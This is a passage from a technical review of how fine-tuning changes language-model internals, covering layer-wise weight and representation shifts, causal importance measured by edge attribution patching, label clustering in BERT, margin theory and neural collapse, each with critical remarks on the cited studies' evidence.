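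Layer 22 changed most on both measures. A cosine similarity of 0.960 is a larger change than it may appear, because it corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, and turning a vector that far requires changing it by at least 28% of its length.

The feature scores probably exaggerate the change, because a feature switches off completely when its input falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 1.0, a drop from 1.1 to 0.9 turns the feature off. The autoencoder also learned its dictionary from the model before fine-tuning, so it may describe the fine-tuned model's vectors poorly.

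Chopra analyzed which features switched on or off and concluded that safety training affects earlier layers more than the other kinds of training do. Measured by cosine similarity, though, safety training also changed layer 22 the most.

### Swapping layers and training only some of them

Zhao and colleagues also tested the layers' importance in two experiments. In the first, they swapped layers from the SFT version of OLMo2-13B into the base version. Replacing the bottom fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, replacing the top fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003.

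These differences are tiny. An accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 0.004 even on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. Testing both models on the same questions does make the comparison more precise. Zhao and colleagues report a similar pattern on other datasets and models, which is better evidence than any of these numbers alone. MMLU is also a weak test of what SFT changed, because it mostly measures knowledge the base model already has.

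Their second experiment produced larger differences. They divided each model into five equal blocks of layers, trained LoRA in selected blocks, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best selection of blocks | Position of the selected blocks, from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28% | 37.5% | second |
| OLMo2-13B | 27% | 30% | second to fourth |
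| OLMo2-32B | 29% | 32% | second and third |

Training only the bottom block gave 22% on OLMo2-13B and 25% on OLMo2-32B. Training only the top block of OLMo2-1B gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for training all layers. The best block in the 7B model lies between 20% and 40% of the way up by Zhao and colleagues' own numbering, although they call it "upper-middle". This is well below the depth where Harada and colleagues found the strongest correlation, so the two studies agree only loosely that the middle layers matter.

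The advantage of middle layers is clearest in the 7B model. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and even if the researchers used all of them, the three-point gains in the two larger models are less than two standard errors. Picking the best of several layer selections also tends to overstate that selection's advantage. The researchers kept the total number of trainable weights roughly constant, so applying LoRA to fewer layers could allow a higher rank in each, which might help regardless of where the layers are.

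A finer test on OLMo2-13B used ten blocks and ToxiGen, a hate speech detection dataset. Accuracy was 45.0% after training the bottom block, rose to 47.7% for the fifth, and fell to 38.2% for the top. The pattern is smooth, which makes it less likely to be noise. But all the scores are below 50%, so none of the models would beat random guessing if the dataset contains equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements.

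### Can the middle layers be both stable and critical?

Zhao and colleagues describe the middle layers as both "stable" and "critical". "Stable" refers to how little those layers change when every layer is trained, and "critical" refers to how well the model performs when only those layers are trained. The two descriptions are compatible because even a small weight change can have a large effect. A change in a middle layer also alters the input to every layer above it.

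Still, the training experiment shows only that changing the middle layers can be enough. In ordinary fine-tuning, most of the improvement might come from changes to other layers. Also, the "stable" representations were found in published models trained on broad instruction data, while the "critical" layers were found in models that the researchers trained with LoRA on specific tasks.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning adds new knowledge to the middle layers and overwrites old knowledge in the top ones. This remains a hypothesis, because their swapping experiment doesn't trace any particular piece of knowledge through the model.

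### Which parts does the fine-tuned model use?

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared how much each layer changed with how important that layer was to the finished model. They fine-tuned all the weights of four generative models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million weights to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

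To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between a model's components. The components include the feed-forward networks and the attention heads, the parallel units that make up self-attention. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on an ordinary input $x$, such as a film review.
2. Run it on a corrupted copy $x'$ that hides the key information, such as the words that express an opinion.
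3. Record how much the corruption changes the signal that each component passes to the next.
4. Multiply that change by the gradient of the score for the correct answer, to estimate how much the answer depends on the connection.

In symbols, the importance of a connection into component $v$ is

$$S = \left| \, \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \nabla_{a_v} \mathcal{L}(x) \cdot \big(a_v(x) - a_v(x')\big) \right] \right|,$$

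where $a_v$ is the signal arriving at $v$, the difference in brackets is the part due to corrupting that one connection, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the lead of the correct answer over the best wrong one. This is a first-order expansion like the one for small weight changes, applied to the signals inside the model. Because it is only an approximation, Li and colleagues also replaced the signals on the top-ranked connections with those from the corrupted run. Performance dropped much more than when they did this to the same number of random connections.

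The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, and many layers contributed almost nothing. The layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the ones with the highest importance scores. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly related to its causal relevance.

That conclusion is slightly stronger than the test supports. Edge attribution patching identifies the parts that the fine-tuned model uses, many of which may have formed during pretraining. A component that recognises negation could be essential for classifying reviews even if fine-tuning never changed it. Measuring the importance of the changes themselves would require undoing them one layer at a time, as in a swapping experiment.

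### The original finding in BERT

The claim that fine-tuning mainly affects the top layers became well established in studies of BERT. Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage), and dependency parsing (identifying the grammatical links between words). They repeated BERT's pretraining three times and averaged the results so that they would not depend on one pretrained model.

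How deep the changes reached varied by task. On ordinary Wikipedia sentences, RSA between the pretrained model and the model fine-tuned on MNLI was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the pretrained one through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5.

Freezing experiments gave a similar ranking of the tasks. Accuracy on MNLI barely fell until the freeze reached the last two layers. SQuAD performance dropped substantially when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing performance dropped with even fewer layers frozen.

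Merchant and colleagues also removed BERT's top layers and fine-tuned the rest. Three layers were enough to come close to the full model's accuracy on MNLI, and five were enough on SQuAD. Together with the freezing results, this means that BERT can learn MNLI by changing only its top few layers, but can also learn it without those layers. There may be no single set of layers that matters for a task like this.

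After fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD, most probe scores for grammatical information fell by no more than a few points. After fine-tuning on parsing, the score for identifying phrases rose by 4.4 points, while the score for identifying relations between entities fell by 2.5. A probe for sentence structure also began to improve around layer 5, close to where RSA showed the parsing model diverging.

*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) extended the probing to whole sentences and to two more encoders, RoBERTa and ALBERT. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. One probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. The table shows how fine-tuning changed this probe's accuracy, in percentage points, when it read only the special token that feeds the classifier.

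| Model | After CoLA, layers 0–6 | After CoLA, layers 7–12 | After SST-2, layers 0–6 | After SST-2, layers 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +0.07 | +4.73 | −1.02 | −4.63 |
| RoBERTa | +0.58 | +5.35 | −2.41 | −7.22 |
| ALBERT | +1.55 | +3.39 | −1.94 | −5.15 |

The upper half changed more in every case. Mosbach and colleagues caution against concluding from this that training on CoLA, which is about grammar, taught the models more about word order, or that training on film reviews made them forget some of it. When they instead gave the probe the average of all the token vectors, BERT's gain in the upper layers after CoLA shrank from 4.73 points to 1.45.

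Much of the information was therefore already present in the other tokens. In RoBERTa, training on CoLA made the special token spread its attention more widely in the last three layers, so it may simply have gathered more of that information. When a probe score falls, the information may still be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

Fine-tuning also made BERT and RoBERTa worse at their original task of filling in hidden words. Mosbach and colleagues restored the pretrained layers one at a time, starting from the top, and found that changes to the last layers had caused most of the decline. One reason may be that the pretrained layer that predicts the hidden words takes its input directly from the top layer, so it is especially sensitive to changes there.

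### Why can some models do without their top layers?

Phang and colleagues showed that a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on Yelp reviews loses little accuracy without its top four layers. They found a likely reason by comparing the layers within each fine-tuned model. Across 12 tasks, the layers of RoBERTa and ALBERT nearly always formed two blocks, with similar representations within each block and sharply different ones between the two. In a 24-layer ALBERT fine-tuned on RTE, the lower block covered roughly the first 10 layers and the upper block the last 14.

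This pattern suggests that the model has largely solved the task before the upper block. A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a layer that isn't needed can leave the vector almost unchanged. Fine-tuning the lower layers was still essential. Performance was much worse when Phang and colleagues trained a new output layer on the intermediate representations of the original pretrained model.

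Skipping layers showed again that a layer can be important without changing much. Skipping only the first layer badly hurt performance on several tasks, including CoLA, even though fine-tuning changes the bottom layers little. The models could often skip several of the later layers with little loss in performance.

ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to spot words that another model has replaced, was an exception. Its later layers differed from one another on most tasks, and removing even one or two of them lowered its accuracy. Phang and colleagues suspect that the different pretraining task is responsible, but did not test this.

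The results for encoders and generative models also conflict on whether changing only the top layers is enough. Changing a few top layers was enough for BERT to learn MNLI, while training only the top fifth of OLMo2 worked poorly on mathematics. The tasks may explain this, since choosing one of three labels could require less new processing than solving a problem in several steps. The training method could also contribute, because Merchant and colleagues updated all the weights in BERT's unfrozen layers, while Zhao and colleagues used LoRA on OLMo2.

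### Why do the top layers change most?

The simplest explanation is that the bottom layers receive only small updates because gradients, which are calculated from the output backwards, shrink at each layer. Both Merchant and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues offer this as a conjecture.

There are two reasons to doubt that gradient size is the whole explanation. First, each layer's output is its input plus a correction,

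$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + F_l\big(h^{(l-1)}\big),$$

so gradients can travel down through the addition without passing through the correction $F_l$. Second, BERT's standard recipe uses Adam, a training algorithm that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. If all of a layer's gradients were 100 times smaller, Adam would move its weights by almost the same distance. The bottom layers would move less if their gradients were also less consistent from step to step, because opposing updates would then cancel out.

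Distance from the loss also cannot explain why some tasks change lower layers than others. The loss is at the top of the model in all three of Merchant and colleagues' tasks, yet parsing changed layers much further down than MNLI did. The parsing model trained for 20 epochs, while the standard recipe uses about three, so longer training may account for some of the difference.

Another explanation, which applies only to representations, is that changes accumulate. As the equation above shows, each layer passes on the changes it receives and adds its own. If 12 layers each added a change of size 1, the total at the top would be 12 if the changes all pointed in the same direction, and typically about 3.5 if their directions were unrelated. The vectors may also grow longer with depth, which would reduce the change relative to their length.

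All of ALBERT's layers share the same weights, so fine-tuning changes the weights of every layer equally. Its upper layers' representations still changed more than its lower layers' in the studies by Phang and by Mosbach. So the top layers' representations can change most even when their weights change no more than those of other layers. But accumulation across layers cannot explain why the weights themselves move further at the top of OLMo2 and the models that Harada and colleagues trained.

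Another possibility is that pretraining leaves the top layers too specialised for the pretraining task. The best evidence comes from speech models. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, studied wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled recordings by identifying hidden stretches of sound. From lower to higher layers, its representations first become less like the original audio features and more informative about words. In the upper layers, they mostly become more like the audio features again, which helps the model identify the hidden sound but makes them less useful for recognising words.

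Fine-tuning for speech recognition changed the upper layers most and stopped this return towards the audio. Replacing those layers' pretrained weights with random ones before fine-tuning on only ten minutes of labelled speech cut the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%, which suggests that the pretrained weights were a poor starting point. Pasad and colleagues note that earlier work found a similar return towards the input in BERT, so this explanation may apply to text encoders too. It is less clear whether it applies to instruction tuning, because a generative model still predicts the next token and needs much of what its top layers already do.

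### When the embeddings move most

When a model learns a new language, the largest weight changes can occur outside the top transformer layers. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-3B on 200,000 Tibetan texts, then fine-tuned it on 50,000 instructions and translations, mostly involving Tibetan. They measured how far each of the model's 435 sets of weights had moved, using L2 distance.

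The largest changes were in the embedding matrix, which supplies the starting vector for each token, and the output matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each token. Feed-forward matrices in the middle-to-upper layers changed the next most. The embedding and output changes make sense because Tibetan was rare in the original training data, so the model had to learn better vectors for Tibetan tokens and become more likely to produce them. The large change in the embeddings also counts against a simple version of the gradient explanation, since they are the weights furthest from the loss.

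Continued pretraining moved the weights an average distance of 2.29 from their original values, while the fine-tuning that followed moved them an average of only 0.358. But fine-tuning used one-fifth the learning rate, so this difference doesn't show that learning to follow instructions inherently requires less change than learning a language.

Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of almost 1 between the changes in the two stages, and conclude that fine-tuning consolidated what the model had already learned. But the correlation compares only how far each set of weights moved, not in which direction. If they measured the second stage's changes from the original model, those changes would include the first stage's, making a high correlation almost inevitable.

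The ranking partly reflects the size of the matrices. Qwen's embedding matrix has a row for each of roughly 150,000 tokens, which gives it about 14 times as many entries as one of the model's feed-forward matrices. If every entry in both matrices moved by the same amount, the embedding matrix's L2 distance would be about 3.7 times as large. Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of entries would show how far a typical weight moved. Zhao and colleagues' weight measure covers only the attention matrices, so it could not have detected the Tibetan pattern.

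## How does fine-tuning separate examples with different labels?

Fine-tuning gathers examples that share a label into fewer clusters and widens the gaps between clusters with different labels. Zhou and Srikumar (2022), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found this in five versions of BERT, from BERT-tiny, with 2 layers and 4.4 million weights, up to BERT-base. They fine-tuned each model separately on five tasks: tagging parts of speech, naming the grammatical relation between two words, sorting questions into 50 types (TREC-50), labeling a preposition's function (what the word expresses by itself), and labeling its role in the sentence. In "she works at a bank", the function of "at" is to mark a place, but its role is to express employment.

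Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT-base for three epochs and the smaller models for ten. The learning rate was 0.0003, at least six times the rates in BERT's standard recipe, so the changes from fine-tuning may be larger than usual. They left out BERT-large because its results varied too much from run to run.

### Finding clusters without training a classifier

An ordinary probe's score depends partly on its classifier. On one preposition task, the accuracy of the same classifier varied by up to 8 points between training runs. To avoid this, Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, developed a method that looks for the clusters directly:

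1. Treat every training example as its own cluster.
2. Merge the two closest clusters that have the same label, measuring the distance between their averages.
3. Undo the merge if the new cluster's convex hull overlaps the hull of a cluster with a different label. In two dimensions, a convex hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around a set of pins.
4. Repeat until no more merges are possible.

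If two convex hulls don't overlap, a flat boundary can separate them. So if each label has one cluster, a flat boundary can separate any two labels. More clusters than labels usually means that at least one label is scattered, and a classifier needs a bent boundary to separate it from the others. The clustering method is greedy, so it can also produce a few more clusters than necessary.

The gap between two clusters is the shortest distance between their hulls. To find it, DirectProbe trains a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary $w \cdot x + b = 0$ as far as possible from both clusters. The closest points on either side satisfy $w \cdot x + b = 1$ and $w \cdot x + b = -1$, so

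$$\text{gap} = \frac{2}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The gap is twice the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. In the rotation example, the two positive film reviews are at (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the two negative ones are at (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). The best boundary for these four reviews has $w = (1/3, 1/3)$ and $b = 0$, which gives a margin of 2.12 and a gap of 4.24.

### From thousands of clusters to about one per label

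In the small models, examples with the same label were scattered at first, and fine-tuning moved them closer together. The table gives results for the last layer. Accuracy is how often a probe, in this case a small neural network, correctly labels held-out examples.

| Model and task | Labels | Clusters before | Clusters after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, parts of speech | 17 | 3,936 | 20 | 90.8% | 91.7% |
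| BERT-tiny, grammatical relations | 46 | 653 | 46 | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| BERT-tiny, preposition function | 40 | 402 | 40 | 74.1% | 74.4% |
| BERT-tiny, TREC-50 | 50 | 399 | 51 | 68.1% | 84.0% |
| BERT-mini, TREC-50 | 50 | 127 | 52 | 74.1% | 88.4% |
| BERT-base, TREC-50 | 50 | 162 | 51 | 85.2% | 90.4% |

The drop in the number of clusters does not predict the gain in accuracy well. BERT-tiny lost over 3,900 clusters on part-of-speech tagging and gained less than one point of accuracy, while on TREC-50 it lost about 350 clusters and gained 16 points. Before fine-tuning, BERT-base had more TREC-50 clusters than BERT-mini, yet its accuracy was 11 points higher. One reason may be that the probe was a neural network, which can learn nonlinear boundaries and so identify a label's examples even when they are scattered across clusters.

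In BERT-base, every task except TREC-50 had one cluster per label even before fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence of useful structure than it may seem. The preposition-function data have 4,282 training examples and 40 labels, so two labels of average size have about 214 examples between them. A flat boundary in a space with 768 coordinates can split almost any 769 points in any way, so most pairs of labels would be separable even if the labels had been assigned at random. The held-out accuracy of 87.75% is better evidence that the pretrained vectors reflect what prepositions mean.

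On tasks that classify whole sentences, pretrained BERT's vectors may show almost no grouping by label. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) measured this grouping in the vectors of the special token that feeds the classifier. It used Fisher's ratio, which divides the variation between label averages by the variation within labels. On four two-label tasks (SST-2, CoLA, RTE and QNLI), the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.09 with 16 examples and at most 0.01 with 256.

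Random labels would give nearly the same ratios. With $K$ labels and $N$ examples, chance produces a ratio of about $(K-1)/(N-K)$. For two labels, this is 0.07 with 16 examples and 0.004 with 256. The exception was AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics. Its ratio with 256 examples was 0.10, about eight times the chance level for four labels, so the vectors already differed noticeably by topic before fine-tuning.

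### Separable clusters still move apart

Fine-tuning keeps moving examples with different labels farther apart even after a flat boundary can separate them. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) measured the smallest gap between any two labels in BERT-base's last layer.

| Task | Smallest gap before | Smallest gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 0.78 | 4.23 | 77.51% | 81.62% |
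| Preposition function | 0.33 | 2.69 | 86.13% | 88.40% |
| Parts of speech | 0.30 | 0.77 | 93.59% | 95.95% |
| Relations between nouns | 0.42 | 4.73 | 86.85% | 90.03% |
| Grammatical relations | 0.35 | 1.08 | 91.52% | 94.82% |

The smallest gap describes only one pair of labels, so other pairs could still have moved closer together. The 2022 study therefore tracked the distance from each label to its nearest neighbour throughout training. On all four separable tasks, every distance grew overall, though some shrank temporarily.

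The labels also kept some of their original arrangement. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distance between every pair of labels (780 pairs for 40 labels) before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the upper layers. They conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the labels' relative positions. But where the correlation is close to 0.5, the old distances account for only about a quarter of the variation in the new ones, so "partly preserves" would be a safer description.

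The same correlations show that fine-tuning did more than multiply every gap by the same factor, which would give a correlation of exactly 1. In the lower layers, the labels moved much less and mostly in the same direction. In a two-dimensional projection of these movements on part-of-speech tagging, the coordinates ranged from −3 to 3 in layer 2 and from −12 to 13 in layer 12.

### Fine-tuning on one task and testing on another

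If wider gaps between labels improve accuracy, then fine-tuning on one task should make the model worse at another when it narrows the gaps between the other task's labels. Zhou and Srikumar tested this by fine-tuning BERT-base on three tasks separately and measuring the effect on the preposition function task each time. To measure it, they trained a new probe on the frozen vectors without further fine-tuning.

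| Fine-tuned on | Labels that moved away from their nearest neighbour | Average change in that distance | Accuracy on preposition function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 87.75% |
| Preposition function | 40 of 40 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Preposition role | 27 of 40 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Parts of speech | 0 of 40 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so it makes sense that fine-tuning on it pulled the 40 functions together. The accuracies fall in the order the hypothesis predicts, but the test set has only 457 examples. Training on preposition role added fewer than four correct answers, and training on preposition function itself added about eight. Training on part-of-speech tagging lost about 21, which is harder to attribute to chance.

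### Training and test examples drift apart

Fine-tuning also made the arrangement of labels in the training set less like the one in the test set. Zhou and Srikumar computed the gaps between labels separately for each set and correlated the two lists. The correlation fell in every case where they could compare it before and after fine-tuning. In BERT-base, for example, it fell from 0.97 to 0.70 on parts of speech and from 0.82 to 0.52 on preposition role.

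The kernel view would predict this, since an update moves an unseen example only to the extent that the model treats it as similar to the training examples.

Fine-tuning reduced accuracy in one of the 25 combinations of model and task. Fine-tuning BERT-small on preposition function lowered the correlation between training and test gaps from 0.82 to 0.44, the lowest value in the study, and lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 85.1%. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that limiting this divergence might help ensure that fine-tuning improves a model, but they say one case is too few for a firm conclusion.

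The accuracy drop amounts to only about five test answers, so it may be noise. A large divergence can also occur with a large improvement. On preposition role, BERT-base's correlation fell almost as low, to 0.52, while its accuracy rose from 74.5% to 81.1%.

### Why does training continue to push correct examples?

Zhou and Srikumar were surprised that the clusters kept moving, since a model can classify separable examples correctly without changing their representations. The clusters kept moving because fine-tuning minimizes a loss, usually the standard cross-entropy loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. This loss keeps falling as $p$ rises, even when the model already classifies the example correctly.

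Let $h$ be an example's representation and $W$ the output layer, with one row of weights per label. If $p$ is now the list of predicted probabilities and $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest, the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation is

$$\nabla_h L = W^\top (p - y).$$

Training pushes $h$ towards the weights of the correct label and away from those of the other labels. It pushes hardest away from the incorrect labels with the highest predicted probabilities. Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly 1, so training still pushes $h$ even when the example is already classified correctly.

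Suppose there are two labels, with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the first is correct.

| Position of the example | Probability of the correct label | Outward push |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.881 | 0.24 |
| (3, 0) | 0.998 | 0.005 |
| (5, 0) | 0.99995 | 0.00009 |

All three examples are on the correct side of the boundary, but training still pushes them outwards. If each training step moved an example by 1% of the push, getting from 1 to 3 would take about 10,000 steps, and getting from 3 to 5 would take about 540,000.

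The push also makes a cluster narrower along this direction, because the examples nearest the boundary move fastest. In the 10,000 steps the first example takes to move from 1 to 3, an example that started at 3 would reach only 3.34, so the distance between them would shrink from 2 to 0.34.

Unlike in this example, real fine-tuning moves representations only indirectly, by changing weights that all the training inputs share, and it changes the output layer at the same time. The movement may also slow down less sharply, because Adam rescales the updates.

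### What margin theory adds

When fine-tuning changes only the output layer, the representations stay fixed. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that if these representations are linearly separable, gradient descent turns the boundary towards the one with the largest possible margin. As the weights grow without limit, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the gradient. An example whose correct label leads by a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as one whose correct label leads by 20.

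The boundary approaches the ideal one very slowly. After $t$ steps, the loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the boundary's distance from the ideal one falls only in proportion to $1/\log t$. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent without weight decay, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam leads to a different result. More importantly, the theorem can't explain why clusters move apart, because it treats the representations as fixed. The gaps between them are then fixed too, and training only moves the boundary within a gap.

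Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks in which every layer trains. They divided the margin by a power of the overall size of the weights, so that it could not grow just because the weights did. They proved that once the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases. The proof requires that multiplying all the weights by a constant $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. A transformer like BERT doesn't meet this condition, partly because it has bias terms and normalises its vectors. The theorem also concerns the margin in the network's output scores, not the gap between clusters in a hidden layer.

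To connect margins to the clusters themselves, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, treated each example's final representation as a list of numbers that training can change freely. For $K$ labels with $n$ examples each, they proved that

$$\text{smallest margin} \le \frac{\lVert W \rVert^2 + \lVert H \rVert^2}{2(K-1)\sqrt{n}},$$

where $H$ contains all the representations. To get the largest margin for a given total size, the model must bring all examples with the same label to a single point and space those points out evenly. The two-label example reaches this limit if each label has one example, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both sides of the formula are then 2.

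### Neural collapse

This evenly spaced arrangement is the end point of neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, discovered in image classifiers. (Representational collapse is something else, the loss of general information that other tasks would need.) Neural collapse has four parts:

- The representations of examples with the same label converge on their average.
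- Those averages become equally long and equally far apart, once the overall average is subtracted. The cosine between any two approaches $-1/(K-1)$, which means an angle of 120 degrees for three labels and about 91 degrees for 50.
- Each label's weights in the output layer line up with that label's average.
- The network's answer becomes the label whose average is nearest.

Papyan and colleagues used seven image datasets with equal numbers of examples per label, and trained for 300 or 350 epochs, continuing long after the networks had fitted nearly every training example. Zhou and Srikumar trained BERT-base for three epochs, on data in which nouns far outnumber interjections. Their correlations also show that the collapse was incomplete, since a complete collapse would have made all the gaps equal and left no relative positions to preserve.

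The training algorithm also matters. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across about 3,900 training runs with small image networks, full collapse did not occur under AdamW, a version of Adam that is now standard for fine-tuning. AdamW shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the gradient. In one comparison, it reduced the spread within labels by 97.2%, against 99.5% for Adam, but the label averages moved only about half as far towards the symmetric arrangement as they did under Adam. Fine-tuning therefore probably tightens clusters, but is less likely to space them evenly.

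The theory closest to fine-tuning is probably in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* by Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022). They required the final representations to stay near a given starting arrangement, much as fine-tuned representations stay near pretrained ones. They proved that training reduces the spread within labels, but the collapse generally remains incomplete. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) covers transformers directly, but its result is about the best possible solution, which a few epochs of fine-tuning may not reach.

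Complete collapse may be impossible in next-token prediction. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) notes that earlier measurements on language models found only partial collapse, and argues that the information a model needs for its predictions sets a lower limit on the spread among representations of contexts with the same next token. For example, "the cat sat on the" and "she put the book on the" might both continue with "table", but the model must represent them differently because their other likely continuations differ.

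### Clusters in generative models

Generative models also form label clusters during fine-tuning, mostly in the upper half of their layers. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on 9,181 questions from MMLU. They compared putting up to five solved examples in the prompt to fine-tuning the model with LoRA until its accuracy was about the same as with five examples.

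At each layer, they took the vector for the prompt's last token and looked for clusters, regions where many of these vectors lay close together. Unlike DirectProbe, their method doesn't use the labels to form clusters. They then compared the clusters with the 57 subjects and with the four answer letters, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

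| Model | Match with subjects, five examples in the prompt (early layers) | Match with answers, fine-tuned (late layers) | Match with answers, five examples in the prompt (late layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | about 0.25 | below 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | about 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | about 0.20 | below 0.05 |

Examples in the prompt produced early clusters that matched the questions' subjects. Without examples, the match was below 0.27. If the examples came from the question's own subject, as is standard on MMLU, all questions on a subject shared the same five examples, so some of the clustering could reflect the repeated text rather than a better grasp of the subject.

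Fine-tuning instead produced four or five large clusters in the late layers, each dominated by one answer letter. For Llama 3 8B, the match between clusters and correct letters was 0.25, close to what its accuracy of 65% would allow. If its clusters had matched its chosen letters exactly and its errors had been spread evenly, the match would have been about 0.28. By the same calculation, the 70B model's accuracy of 78.5% would allow about 0.51.

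The change began around the middle of the network. In Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning left about 50% of each question's nearest neighbours unchanged at layer 13, but only 30% at layer 17. Doimo and colleagues warn that density estimates become unreliable in spaces with more than about 15 to 20 effective dimensions, and a few layers exceeded that range.

Safety training can also create clusters. On a synthetic task, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that safety training separated the representations of safe and unsafe inputs, and that stronger methods separated them further. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) appears to disagree. It found that harmful prompts and mathematics problems mostly activated the same directions, sometimes with more overlap than between two sets of harmful prompts.

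These findings are compatible because two groups can vary along the same directions and still be far apart. The positive and negative film reviews in the earlier example both vary in the same direction, from top left to bottom right, but there is a gap of 4.24 between them.

Fine-tuning can also make two versions of a model easy to tell apart. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that models trained on wrong answers had representations almost linearly separable from those of their honest counterparts. In four of five architectures, the separation appeared within the first few layers. However, any difference between two training runs could cause some of this separation, so dishonesty may not explain all of it.

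### Do wider gaps cause better accuracy?

The best evidence that gaps matter comes from the errors a classifier makes. Zhou and Srikumar divided pairs of labels into three groups by the size of the gap between them in BERT-base. On the preposition role task, the group with the smallest gaps contained 54% of all pairs but accounted for 97% of the errors. Differences of scale cannot explain this, because all the gaps were measured in the same representation. But the small gaps may not cause the errors, since labels with similar meanings may be both close together and hard to distinguish, even for a person.

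Comparisons between models are less reliable because distance depends on scale. Multiplying every vector by five makes every distance five times as large, although a probe with weights one-fifth the size would give the same outputs as before. BERT limits this problem by normalising the vectors at the end of each layer, which keeps their lengths roughly fixed. But even vectors of fixed length can all spread out from their average, which increases the distances within labels as well as between them.

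Zhou and Srikumar acknowledge that they did not measure the spread within clusters. If the gap between clusters doubles but the spread triples, unseen examples could be more likely to fall on the wrong side. *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2025) used the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. This score accounts for spread and does not change when all distances grow by the same factor. For words such as "uh-huh" and "um", fine-tuning raised the score in most cases. However, these clusters came from an algorithm rather than from labels, and the study did not show that the tighter clusters improved accuracy.

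A wide gap between classes in the training data also does not guarantee good performance on new examples. Lyu and Li point out that image networks can easily fit randomly labelled data. The loss pushes those arbitrary groups apart too, even though the labels contain nothing that could carry over to a new image. *CÆNL* (2026) notes, in a review of the theory, that collapse can coexist with poor generalisation when the signal in the data is weak. Theoretical results that link collapse to good generalisation need extra assumptions. *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) proves that tight clusters and low test loss arise together in a three-layer network if the data are well separated to begin with.

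A model can also be accurate without forming distinct clusters. Llama 3 8B was about as accurate with five examples in the prompt as it was after fine-tuning, but its clusters barely matched the answers when it was prompted. Examples can lie close to a boundary and still be on the correct side. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) similarly found that changing the pretraining data made a fine-tuned model's representations cluster more strongly, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

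The cross-task test is therefore the main evidence for a causal effect, and it covers one model and one target task. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging brought the 40 preposition functions closer together, but it may also have removed information that distinguished them, which would lower accuracy regardless of the gaps between clusters. A more direct test would keep the task and training data the same, add a loss term that widens or narrows the gaps relative to the spread within clusters, and measure held-out accuracy over many random seeds.

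## What happens to knowledge and inputs that the training data do not cover?

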